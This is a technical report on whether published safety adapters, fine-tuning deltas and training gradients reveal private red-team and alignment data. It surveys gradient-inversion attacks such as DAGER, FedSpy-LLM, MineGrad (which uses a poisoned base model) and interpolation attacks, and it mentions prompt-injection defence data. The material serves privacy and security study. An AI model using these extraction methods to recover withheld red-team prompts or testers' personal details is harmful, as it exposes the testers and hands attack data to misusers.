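# What released adapters and safety fine-tuning deltas reveal about private red-team and alignment data

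## What a published safety adapter contains and what could leak from it

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a huge amount of general text, then fine-tunes it on smaller, selected datasets so that it follows instructions and gives useful answers. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second phase that trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick it. Like all fine-tuning, it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its output.

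After safety fine-tuning, developers sometimes publish the changed weights, or only the change, and keep the training examples private. Publishing the weights lets other people run and test the safer model. The examples may include attacks that work, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes data collected to steer a model's behaviour as a significant competitive asset. Publishing the weights while keeping the examples private makes sense only if the weights do not reveal the examples. Whether they do depends on what the examples were, the form of the release, and which parts of each example the training acted on.

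In this report, the base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and it is often already a finished chat model. The delta is the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights.

### The private data

The simplest safety dataset is a list of harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used one called DirectRefusal to make three reasoning models safer in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. The refusals can be very repetitive. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) pairs every harmful prompt with a reply drawn at random from 20 stock sentences, such as "I can't comply with that", and includes two harmless prompts in the training set for each harmful one.

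Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Red-team transcripts contain more detail because they record both the tester's attempts and the model's replies. A transcript may show which approaches failed, how the tester reworded them, and what the model revealed when one succeeded. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) warns that this work can create information hazards that enable misuse, and calls for strict control over who has access. To train on a transcript, a developer can keep the tester's turns and replace the unsafe reply with a safe one.

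Alternatively, the developer can keep both replies as a preference pair, in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked better. Models can write both answers. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, took the better answer from a safer model and the worse one from the model they wanted to fix. They then discarded pairs where the two answers differed too little in risk or where even the better one was not safe enough. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, built pairs against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a web page or document so that the model obeys them instead of the user. The undefended model wrote both the preferred answer, which does the user's task, and the rejected answer, which does the planted one.

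Safety examples make up a small share of the data used to fine-tune a general-purpose model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, says that the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model used 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642 (about 4%) came from three safety collections. The preference stage used 200,000 prompts, of which 11,881 (about 6%) were safety prompts. For every prompt, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much weaker model of the same family, so even the safety pairs were not built to contrast safe answers with unsafe ones. The reinforcement-learning set, roughly 100,000 prompts, covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category. The delta of a model like this therefore mostly reflects non-safety data, whereas a dedicated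 safety adapter can be trained on just safety data and a little harmless chat, so results on one may not hold for the other.

### Four forms of release

The leading method for making a weight change small enough to pass around is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the adapted model computes with

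W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, α is a scaling constant that the developer picks, and (α/r)BA is the delta for that matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains that A usually starts from random values and B from zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers where a full delta would need 16.8 million, but the adapter's delta can have at most r independent directions.

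Safety training seems to need very few directions of weight change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough for the best balance of safety and reasoning ability. When they trained all the weights instead, the delta's stable rank, roughly the number of directions that account for much of the change, was between 40 and 100 in most layers of their 14-billion-parameter model. An outsider can therefore get a far more complicated delta from a fully fine-tuned checkpoint, for similar behaviour. Their study was about preserving reasoning and does not establish whether the extra directions contain any information about the prompts.

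An outsider may meet the delta in any of four forms.

The first is a LoRA adapter on its own. *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues at Meta, is an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct meant to defend against prompt injection, and it is available to anyone who leaves contact details. The constant α can still be adjusted after training. Chen and colleagues used it to move the larger, 70-billion-parameter version gradually between its undefended and defended states, and anyone who downloads an adapter can adjust α in the same way.

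A developer can also publish a full checkpoint whose base model is public. Subtracting the base model's weights from the checkpoint's gives the delta, up to rounding. Microsoft's *HARC* release has adapters for two base models in one repository and the merged full models in two others. In a case like this, an outsider can learn almost the same things from the adapter as from the checkpoint, because they can use either one to closely approximate the other.

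A series of checkpoints reveals more. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several public checkpoints, including five successive versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base, one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference training, and two from reinforcement learning. Neighbouring versions differ by one stage, so an outsider can isolate the change that the preference data made. The stages are not always cleanly separated; for instance, the final supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates.

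The last form is a safety patch, a small change that a vendor ships between major versions to fix a particular unsafe behaviour. Arif and colleagues propose such patches by analogy with software updates. Their patch is a learned prefix of 50 artificial tokens that the user puts in front of every input. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds 0.003% to the parameter count of Llama-2-7B. A LoRA adapter trained on one narrow problem would serve the same purpose. A patch has the most narrowly focused training data of these releases, since all of it concerns the flaw the patch fixes.

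Neither of the two named safety adapters uses private data, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. *HARC* (Chua and Wu, 2026) takes its harmful prompts and refusals from a published training set and its harmless prompts from UltraChat, which is also public. Chen and colleagues started from a generic instruction dataset and planted one example's instruction inside another's. Both adapters are therefore good test objects, because researchers can check any attempted recovery against the true data, which they can't do when a developer withholds its red-team transcripts.

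### Which text the training acts on

A training example has parts, and the training treats them differently. In supervised fine-tuning with masked prompts, for a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the tokens of the reply. The prompt appears only behind the bar, as a condition. Training raises the probability of the refusal given the request, and nothing in the formula asks the model to make the request itself more likely. The reply is a training target and the prompt is context.

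Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the method that both Arif and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used, compares the preferred answer y⁺ with the rejected answer y⁻:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

π is the model in training, π₀ a frozen copy from before, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that sets how strictly the first must stay near the second. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, so the preferred answer need not become more likely in absolute terms. It only has to gain on the other one. Again the prompt stands behind the bar.

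In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

| Training method | Text it makes more likely | Text it makes less likely | Text the model reads only as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, prompts masked | The refusal or other safe reply | None directly | The harmful prompt and the tester's earlier turns |
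| Preference optimisation | The preferred answer, relative to the rejected one | The rejected answer, relative to the preferred one | The prompt that both answers share |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own replies that score above average | The model's own replies that score below average | The prompt |

In all three rows, the harmful prompt, which is usually the part a developer most wants to protect, is only context. This is the main reason to expect less leakage from safety training than from, say, fine-tuning on a book, but the argument is weaker than it looks for several reasons.

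Prompt masking is optional, and if a developer leaves it off, the model is trained to predict the prompts as well as the replies. Even with masking, a safe reply can repeat part of the prompt. A stock refusal reveals nothing about the request, but one that names the document the user wanted to forge puts that detail in the training target. In preference training, the loss also includes the rejected answer, which may be the most dangerous text in the dataset. Training lowers that answer's probability, but this still changes the model in a way specific to that text.

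Some methods use the prompt in training without training the model to reproduce it. The HARC adapter is trained with a conventional term that teaches refusals and a further term that acts on the model's internal state while it reads a harmful prompt. The second term pushes the state towards a direction that represents harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, and towards one that represents refusal at a token of the chat template that follows. In every row, the weight update depends on numbers the model computed from the prompt. This dependence makes gradient inversion possible, which is the recovery of examples from the gradient computed on them.

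Barbero and colleagues found direct evidence that reinforcement learning can leak training questions too. They compared a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths questions with its base model. The trained model assigned a higher probability to many of the training questions, with some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and it reproduced some word for word. The researchers call the result surprising and do not have a mechanism to explain it. The experiment used maths problems and an open model, so it does not establish a leakage rate for harmful prompts, but it does show that text can leak even when it is never a training target.

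In the common policy-gradient form of reinforcement learning, each update is the score multiplied by a gradient computed on the prompt and reply. Thinking Machines estimate that a model trained this way learns only about one bit per attempt, because the only new information in each attempt is a single score. That bound applies to what the model learns about the scoring rule, so it does not limit how much information about the prompt the gradient carries.

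### A scale of leakage

"The adapter leaks its training data" can describe five very different levels of leakage. Suppose a developer has trained an adapter on 10,000 private red-team prompts that get a model to write phishing emails.

1. Objective or topic. An outsider learns that the training concerned phishing. Often the release notes state as much, and then nothing is lost. The exception is a safety patch for a flaw the vendor has not described. Knowing the topic tells an attacker where to probe copies that have not yet received the patch, so the people at risk are the users of those copies.

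2. Size and mixture of the dataset. An outsider learns that there were about 10,000 prompts, two harmless ones to each harmful one, with few in languages other than English. The loss is mainly commercial, since good mixtures are expensive to find: the *Olmo 3* team trained separate models on up to 100,000 examples from each category to choose theirs. Thin coverage of a language or a technique is also useful to an attacker.

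3. Membership of a known text. An outsider who already holds a prompt finds out whether the developer trained on it. This can expose a tester, if the prompt is traceable to one person. It can also serve the public, by showing that a developer trained on the questions of a safety test and that its score on the test means little.

4. Paraphrase. An outsider obtains new text with the same meaning and structure as a private prompt. For misuse this may be nearly as bad as the original, since a persuasive cover story often survives rewording. A paraphrased test question can spoil a test, because another developer can train on it. The commercial loss is also real at this level: Barbero and colleagues trained a base model on data they had drawn out of an aligned one and recovered much of the original's performance.

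5. Verbatim recovery. An outsider gets exact wording, names or numbers. Here the testers' privacy is most exposed, because people type real details into long conversations. Exact wording also matters for attacks that a computer search has produced, such as strings of odd characters that can stop working when a few of them change.

The levels run from general to specific, but the more specific ones are not always harder. A membership test requires the outsider to have the text already, and it can still fail. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted documents once into the late training of a 1-billion-parameter model and compared the result with a twin that had otherwise been trained on identical data. With false alarms held to 1%, their standard test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. When they pooled evidence from 13 documents,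 each matched with a similar one left out of training, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been used. The documents were encyclopaedia pages, scientific papers and forum posts rather than safety prompts, but the results suggest that whether a membership test works can depend on whether it is applied to one text or a dozen.

Whether recovered text counts as verbatim or as a paraphrase also depends on how similarity is measured. One question that Barbero and colleagues extracted from a model matched a training example almost completely, except that the multiple-choice options had different numbers. A letter-by-letter comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorised text, while a comparison of meaning scored it at 0.99. The comparison of meaning is sensible for a maths problem, but it would be badly misleading for a tester's name or telephone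 number, where the exact characters matter.

### Whether the data would fit

An adapter can be large enough to contain its training set. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-16 adapter, trained for another purpose, that covers all the main matrices of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. It has 43.6 million parameters, which take up about 87 megabytes at 16 bits each. Ten thousand prompts of 60 tokens each take up about 1.2 megabytes at 16 bits per token number, or slightly more if the vocabulary exceeds 65,536 tokens. The adapter file is over 70 times larger than the prompts.

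That comparison overstates the adapter's capacity, because a network cannot store data in every bit of its weights. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after long training, which reduces the capacity to 10.9 megabytes. The prompts also need less space, because a language model already predicts most of each sentence. By the same account, a typical training set adds only around 1 bit per token, or 75 kilobytes for the whole collection. Prompts with unusual wording would need more. Even a rank-1 adapter of the same layout, the rank that sufficed for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, would have room for about 9 bits per token.

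Only the smallest releases come near the limit. The 50-token prefix from Arif and colleagues holds roughly 200,000 numbers. At 2 bits each, that is about 50 kilobytes, less than the 75 kilobytes that 10,000 prompts would need. But the 2-bit figure comes from ordinary network weights and may not apply to a prefix. Even a prefix too small for 10,000 prompts could still hold a few hundred.

The adapter has room to memorise its training data, but it may not do so. Training stores what lowers the loss, and when the prompts are masked and the responses are 20 stock refusals, there is very little to store. Picking one refusal out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, and because the choice is random, none of those bits concern the prompt. A model can reach a low loss on such data by learning to recognise harmful requests in general, without memorising any of them. Swadha and colleagues compared adapters trained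 to print a document with adapters trained only on answers that the document had shaped. Their trained readers recovered far more of the text from the first kind, although both had ample room for it.

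## How text is recovered from a single training gradient

At each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the loss and computes the gradient, which has one number per weight giving how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A finished adapter is typically the result of hundreds or thousands of these steps, whereas a gradient comes from just one batch, so an attacker can recover text more easily from a gradient. Anyone who had all the gradients from a training run, along with the starting weights and the optimiser's settings, could compute the finished adapter. Data that nobody can recover from these therefore can't be recovered from the adapter either.

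Developers do not normally publish gradients with their safety adapters. Research on recovering training data from gradients comes from federated learning, in which hospitals, banks or phone users keep their data and send only gradients or weight updates to a central server. The experiments below used film reviews, news items, grammar examples, clinical notes and photographs, not red-team prompts. The algebra is the same for any text, but the results depend on how many tokens a batch contains and how repetitive they are. Safety data may differ from film reviews in both respects.

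### Why a gradient contains its inputs

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix. Write X for the input, with one row per token, W for the weights and Y for the output:

Y = XW

The weight in row j and column k of W multiplies the jth coordinate of every token and adds the result to the kth coordinate of that token's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for this weight is each token's jth coordinate times the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's kth output, added up over all the tokens. For all the weights at once, this is

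∂L/∂W = Xᵀ (∂L/∂Y)

Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the tokens' input vectors. The attacker does not know the coefficients in this sum, which come from ∂L/∂Y.

Suppose a batch has two tokens, "open" and "door", and the model represents each with four numbers:

open = (1, 0, 2, 1)

door = (0, 1, 1, −1)

The layer has two outputs, and ∂L/∂Y happens to be (2, 1) for "open" and (−1, 3) for "door". The two columns of the gradient are then

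2 × open − 1 × door = (2, −1, 3, 3)

1 × open + 3 × door = (1, 3, 5, −2)

The attacker sees only the right-hand sides. In both columns, the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Every mixture of "open" and "door" satisfies these two equations, so the attacker can use them to test any word. "Open" passes, since 2 = 2 × 1 + 0 and 1 = 1 − 0, and so does "door". "Window", at (1, 1, 0, 2), fails because its third number is 0, not 3.

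The attacker can find the two words by checking which tokens in the model's finite vocabulary have vectors in the plane spanned by the columns. A wrong token is very unlikely to lie in that plane by accident. Without the vocabulary, the columns would not determine the words, because infinitely many pairs of vectors span the same plane. The test stops working when the batch has too many tokens. Four tokens with independent vectors, in a layer with at least four outputs, can fill all four dimensions, so every word passes.

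### Guessing a text and comparing gradients

An early attack, introduced by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019, starts from random dummy data, computes its gradient, and keeps adjusting the data to bring that gradient closer to the real one. This suits images, whose pixels can change smoothly. One word can't change smoothly into another, so an attacker who wants text has to optimise vectors and then replace each with a real token, which may be the wrong one.

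*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reviews attempts to adapt the idea to text. TAG (2021) added a penalty that made the optimisation more stable, and LAMP (2022) used a language model to favour natural-sounding reconstructions. According to the review, neither went beyond batches of four. FILM (2022) reached batches of 128 by reading the tokens from the gradient of the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into vectors, and then searching for a plausible order. This works only if training updates the embedding layer, which fine-tuning usually leaves frozen.

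The matching attacks were unreliable even on single sentences. Given the gradient of "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night", LAMP returned "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". Researchers usually score these attacks with ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, or ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, both out of 100 here. On grammar examples like this one, with the small model GPT-2, LAMP's ROUGE-1 was 73 for one sentence and 9 for a batch of eight.

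### Testing every token in the vocabulary

Those LAMP results come from *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an attack that uses the plane test instead of guessing. The attack works best on decoder models, the type behind chat assistants, and has two stages.

The first stage identifies which tokens the batch contains. An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, first multiplies each token's vector by the query, key and value matrices. The attack takes the gradient of the query matrix in the first attention layer and computes the subspace spanned by its columns, which corresponds to the plane in the toy case. For every token in the vocabulary, it then computes the vector that the token would have sent into the layer and measures how far that vector is from the subspace. A distance below 0.00001 counts as a match. In GPT-2 the vector also depends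 on the token's position, so the attack tests every token at every position. Llama models add position later, so the first stage yields a single unordered set of tokens.

The second stage uses the second attention layer to put the tokens in order. At that layer, each token's vector depends on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so the attack can build each text from left to right. It takes a possible first token, appends each of the tokens found in the first stage, runs the result through the first block of the model, and checks whether the new vector lies in the subspace of the second layer's gradient. It keeps the continuations that pass and repeats until none can be extended.

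In one test on GPT-2, the attack was run on 32 sentences totaling 391 tokens. The first stage cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second stage left exactly the right 32. The attack needs only the first block of the model, so it remains feasible for large models, although a batch of 128 on Llama-2 7B took over two hours.

The main requirement is that the batch contains fewer tokens in total than the model's hidden width (the length of its token vectors), which is 768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama-2 7B. With batches of 128 short sentences, Petrov and colleagues report ROUGE-1 scores between 98.2 and 99.7 on Llama-2 across three datasets. On GPT-2, where such batches reach or exceed the limit, the scores were 30, 14 and 0. Even the score of 30 required a workaround that artificially shrinks the subspace so that some tokens fail the test again. Larger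 models therefore leak more per gradient, because they have more dimensions for distinguishing tokens.

Safety batches can fall on either side of this limit. If each 60-token phishing prompt from the earlier example came with a ten-token refusal, the test would work on batches of up to 58 prompt-refusal pairs for a model with Llama-2 7B's width. A single red-team transcript of 5,000 tokens would exceed the limit.

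### Prompts leak even when they are only context

Masking the prompts during safety training does not protect them from this attack. In the main *DAGER* experiments, the model was learning to classify sentences, for example as positive or negative reviews, and the attack recovered the sentences even though they were never training targets. With ordinary next-word prediction, the attack's scores stayed above 99, and the token it missed was the last one in each text. That token is a target but never an input, so its vector is not in the sum.

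This attack depends on whether a token entered the model and affected the loss. A masked prompt does both, because the model processes it while predicting the refusal. In preference training, the rejected answer also passes through the model, so the gradient contains its tokens along with those of the preferred answer. The exception is an example the model already handles almost perfectly, which adds so little to the batch's gradient that rounding errors can obscure its contribution among those of the other examples.

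The attack also works on a model that has already been fine-tuned. When Petrov and colleagues repeated it on a GPT-2 fine-tuned for two epochs, the scores hardly changed. This matters more for safety training than for most federated learning, because safety training usually starts from a finished chat model.

Repetitive data is a bigger obstacle. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reports that the *DAGER* attack often merges texts that begin alike and repeats plausible tokens when several texts share a gradient. In one example, a review's "lack of choreography" was recovered as "lack of money". Red-team data could be more prone to these errors, since testers reword the same request many times and developers reuse stock refusals.

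Their own attack separates such mixtures by working with whole sentences. It first uses each attention head's part of the gradient to narrow the vocabulary to a small pool, then builds many candidate sentences from that pool. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and picks the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. At batches of 128, it recovers parts of the text, much more than earlier attacks do.

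*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the strict threshold in the token test. It starts with arbitrary vectors and moves them gradually towards the subspace, so a small numerical error no longer rules out the right token. It slightly outperformed the *DAGER* attack on clean gradients from Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open chat model, and it tolerates rounding and some added noise. All of these attacks, however, had access to the gradients of full weight matrices.

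### What changes with a LoRA adapter

With a LoRA adapter, only the thin matrices A and B get gradients. A receives the input first and has r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, so its gradient contains only r weighted sums of the input vectors, while the gradient of a full query matrix in Llama-2 7B contains 4,096. B's gradient adds little, because A has already compressed each token to r numbers. The token test therefore works only if the whole batch has fewer than r tokens.

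Petrov and colleagues tested this attack on Llama-3.1 8B with a rank-256 adapter. They first trained the adapter for three epochs, because the matrix B starts at zero and the gradient of the matrix A is zero or close to it until B has grown. The recovered text scored about 95 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

Most adapters have a much lower rank. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the usual range as 1 to 64 and reports that the *DAGER* attack degraded badly on 16-token texts when the rank was below 16. The exact test can therefore fail on a rank-16 adapter when the text is longer than a short sentence. At rank 1, which was enough for the safety adapters of Xue and Mirzasoleiman, the gradient of A is a single weighted sum of every token in the batch.

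A gradient that fails the exact test can still help recover text. Meerza and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the directions a low-rank gradient does not constrain. If token vectors have 4,096 dimensions and the gradient covers 16 of them, a candidate can change freely in the other 4,080 without affecting the match, so many wrong texts fit as well as the right one. Their attack, FedSpy-LLM, returns to matching gradients but adds penalties that keep each candidate close to the subspace the gradient covers and discourage movement in the unconstrained directions. It then orders the tokens by trying each one in the next position and keeping the one whose gradient is closest in direction to the real gradient.

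They compared it with the *DAGER* attack on batches of four grammar examples, first using gradients for all the weights and then using gradients from SLoRA, a version of LoRA for federated learning. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Model | DAGER, all weights | DAGER, LoRA | FedSpy-LLM, all weights | FedSpy-LLM, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 58.2 | 94.3 | 61.9 |
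| Llama-2 7B | 100 | 48.7 | 96.6 | 55.7 |

Switching to LoRA reduced text recovery for both attacks by far more than the difference between the two attacks. That makes sense, because a penalty can only help the search choose among the many texts that match the gradient and cannot restore information that the gradient lacks. Recovery also fell the most on Llama-2, the closest of the three models to a current chat model.

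With a ROUGE-1 score of 56 and a ROUGE-2 score of 36, the outsider still recovers about half the words and about a third of the word pairs. On the earlier scale of leakage, this would be enough to identify the topic of a red-team prompt and sometimes to paraphrase it, but not to recover names or numbers reliably. Even an attack that used gradients for all the weights reconstructed "baby olivero" in one clinical note as "baby oliver".

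### Lower rank and the recovery of images

Experiments on images suggest that which weights are trained can matter more than the rank. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* that attackers could reconstruct small images from the gradients of LoRA-style fine-tuning but did poorly on large ones. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied why the reconstructions fail by attacking LoRA adapters on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them much like tokens. The recovered pictures often had the right patches in the wrong places, because the weights that encode position were frozen and had no gradient.

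They then added trainable position weights to each layer. With these weights, an attack that already used an image generator to keep its guesses realistic recovered pictures about 10 decibels better on a standard quality measure, roughly a tenfold cut in squared error. The gain was nearly the same at rank 16, the lowest rank they tried, as in their main test. It shrank at batch sizes of 16 and 32, where many images share one gradient.

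The figures do not apply to text, because images have no vocabulary to test against and the attack relied on a generator trained on similar pictures. But text models have a close parallel in the embedding layer, which FILM exploited. If a developer trains this layer along with the adapter, the embedding layer's gradient can directly reveal which tokens appeared in the batch, whatever the adapter's rank.

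### Attackers who tamper with the model

Most of the attacks so far need only a passive attacker, or "honest but curious" server in the federated-learning literature, which runs the training as agreed and studies the gradients it receives. A malicious server alters the model before sending it out, so that the gradients it gets back reveal more. The attack by Badiya and colleagues falls in between, because the server follows the agreed training but chose an architecture that leaks. They argue that users would accept the extra position weights because these also improve the model's accuracy.

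MineGrad, the attack by Sami and colleagues, needs a fully malicious server. With a rank-4 adapter and 16 tokens, a passive attacker sees only four mixtures of the tokens per adapter matrix and has no general way to separate them. MineGrad avoids this problem by making each mixture consist almost entirely of one token.

The server supplies a poisoned base model and the adapter's starting values. It gives every position in the text its own pair of coordinates and fills them with very large numbers. It then sets the adapter so that each of the r mixtures depends on one position's pair, so that position's token outweighs all the others. Dividing by a known constant and subtracting the position's numbers leaves the token's vector. The server also sets the layers to pass their input through unchanged, so each layer receives the same tokens and can expose a different group of r tokens.

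At rank 4, the attack recovers four tokens from one layer and all 16 from four layers. On RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect for five datasets. The attack did as well with rank-2 adapters in enough layers as with a rank-16 adapter in a single layer, so a low rank offers little protection against this attacker. Larger batches protect more, though the attack still recovered between 42% and 52% of the tokens at 64 texts per batch.

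Researchers disagree about how realistic attacks by malicious servers are. Guo and colleagues consider them impractical because users can inspect the model they receive and notice the changes. Sami and colleagues reply that federated training often runs unattended in the background, that people download base models without formal checks, and that their attack needs only one round. They accept that the poisoned model performs badly at its actual task. A safety team that evaluated its base model before training would almost certainly notice this.

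The outsider in this report is in a weaker position than either kind of server. They did not choose the base model or the adapter's starting values, so they cannot use MineGrad, and they have only the sum of many updates rather than individual gradients. The position is different if a developer fine-tunes a base model from an unknown uploader, who could have prepared it in advance. Sami and colleagues cite earlier work by Feng and Tramèr (2024) on corrupted base models that still train normally, which ordinary performance tests might not catch.

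## Why a finished adapter is harder to invert than a gradient

In federated averaging, a widely used form of federated learning, each participant trains on its own data for several steps and returns only the resulting weights. The server has the weights from before and after training, but not the gradients of the individual steps. Someone who compares a released checkpoint with its base model has similar information, so attacks on federated averaging are the closest guide to what a finished adapter reveals.

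The server still knows much more than the downloader. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) assumes that the server knows the architecture, the loss and the training procedure. Participants also tell it how many examples they have, because it needs that number to weight the average.

| | Federated server | Someone who downloads an adapter |
|---|---|---|
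| Starting weights | All of them | The base model's, but seldom the adapter's own |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Both, and often plain gradient descent | Only what the developer publishes, and often Adam |
| Batch size and number of epochs | Usually both | Only what the developer publishes |
| Number of steps | Easy to compute from the settings | Easy to compute only with the settings and the dataset's size |
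| Intermediate states | One set of weights per round | None, unless the developer publishes checkpoints |
| Data behind each update | One participant's examples, typically a few dozen in experiments | The whole training set, often thousands of examples |

Not knowing the training settings is a fairly small problem for an attacker. In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) gave their attack the wrong batch size and number of epochs but the right total number of steps. It recovered 51% to 56% of the images, compared with 63% when the settings were correct. An attacker can also try several plausible settings and keep the best result. The starting weights and the amount of data matter more.

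### The unknown starting values of a LoRA adapter

An outsider can subtract the base model from a fully fine-tuned checkpoint to see what training changed, but can't do the same for the matrix A of a LoRA adapter. This claim is derived from the LoRA formula, not from an experiment.

Write A₀ for the random values from which A starts. Under plain gradient descent, each step adds a weighted sum of the batch's token vectors to every row. At the end of training,

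A = A₀ + ΔA

where each row of ΔA is still a mixture of token vectors. The token test in the *DAGER* attack, which checks whether a token's vector lies in the space that such mixtures span, would need ΔA. The adapter file contains only the sum, and developers seldom publish A₀.

In the earlier toy example, every mixture of "open" and "door" had a third number equal to twice the first plus the second. Suppose training adds the mixture (2, −1, 3, 3) to a row of A that started at (0.5, 1, −0.3, 0.2). The file then contains (2.5, 0, 2.7, 3.2). Twice the first number plus the second is now 5, but the third number is 2.7, so the pattern that identified the two words is gone.

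The matrix B starts from zero, so its final value is its whole change, with no random part hiding it. But its columns are mixtures of the error signals at the layer's output, which depend on the surrounding text and the rest of the model, so an attacker has no fixed list of vectors to test them against. Merging the adapter into the base model doesn't help the attacker, because the rows of the product BA are mixtures of the rows of A, including their random part.

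This protection is easy to lose because software generates A₀ from a seed, usually a small integer, and a developer who publishes the training script may publish the seed with it. An outsider could also guess seeds and check each guess, since subtracting the right A₀ from the trained A would normally leave a much smaller matrix than subtracting an unrelated one. If a developer trains two adapters from the same seed, subtracting one A from the other cancels A₀.

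### Attacks on many steps at once

The simplest way to attack a multi-step update is to treat it as one large gradient at the starting weights. Baglin and colleagues note that the approximation error grows with the number of steps, because the later gradients come from weights the attacker never saw. When Dimitrov and colleagues tried this attack on a 100-step update, they recovered 7% of the images.

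Their own attack simulates the participant's training. It starts from random images, trains a copy of the network on them from the known starting weights, and compares the resulting update with the real one. It then adjusts the images to reduce the difference, and repeats. Since each real image appears once per epoch, the attack keeps a separate set of guessed images for each epoch, penalises differences between the sets' averages, and merges the sets at the end.

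Each participant had 50 small images, and the network had only four layers. After 100 steps, the attack recovered 48.5% of handwritten characters and 46% of colour photographs to a set standard of quality. After 500 steps, it recovered 21.4% and 6.7%. But recovery of the characters rose from 37% after 10 steps in one epoch to 55% after 50 steps over ten epochs, probably because training had used each image several times.

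The attack did worse on networks that had already been partly trained. With the labels known, it recovered 65.5% of the characters in the first round of federated training and 38.4% in the eleventh. Safety training starts from a model that has already had far more training than that.

Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, avoid the simulation. Write w₀ for the starting weights and w_T for the weights after T steps. Their attack looks for a point on the straight line between them,

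ŵ = αw₀ + (1 − α)w_T, with α between 0 and 1,

where the gradient of the participant's whole dataset is nearly parallel to the update. The training path usually curves. In the simplest picture, the gradient points to one side of the line at the start and to the other side at the end, so somewhere between them it must point along the line. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a point exists in two dimensions, under some conditions. A path through millions of dimensions could twist so that no such point exists, but in their tests over 90% of each gradient's magnitude lay in one plane. For one set of 50-step updates, the best point on the line gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update (1 would be exactly parallel), against 0.87 at one end.

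The attacker can then use an ordinary gradient-matching attack at ŵ, adjusting α along with the images. The attacker needs only the two sets of weights and the number of examples. The table gives the average reconstruction quality, in decibels, for 50 colour photographs. Zhu and colleagues describe images below 18 decibels as visibly corrupted.

| Training steps | Update treated as one gradient | Simulated training | Point on the line |
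|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.9 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 250 | 12.1 | Not run (needed 102 GB of memory) | 18.3 |

Searching the line was also up to 100 times faster than simulation. On handwritten characters, the two methods were about equally good after 100 or more steps. Baglin and colleagues still searched the line in 2026.

In the comparison, the simulation often matched the real update more closely than the other attack did, yet produced worse images. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on different data can lead from the same starting weights to the same final weights. If so, someone attacking a long training run may find a dataset that reproduces the delta exactly and still have the wrong data.

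Neither attack comes near the scale of safety training. Zhu and colleagues tested their attack on up to 200 images, with reconstruction quality falling as the number rose, and reported in 2023 that no existing attack could reconstruct a few hundred. For a LoRA adapter, the starting point of the line from w₀ to w_T is also unknown, because A₀ is missing.

### The numbers for a safety run

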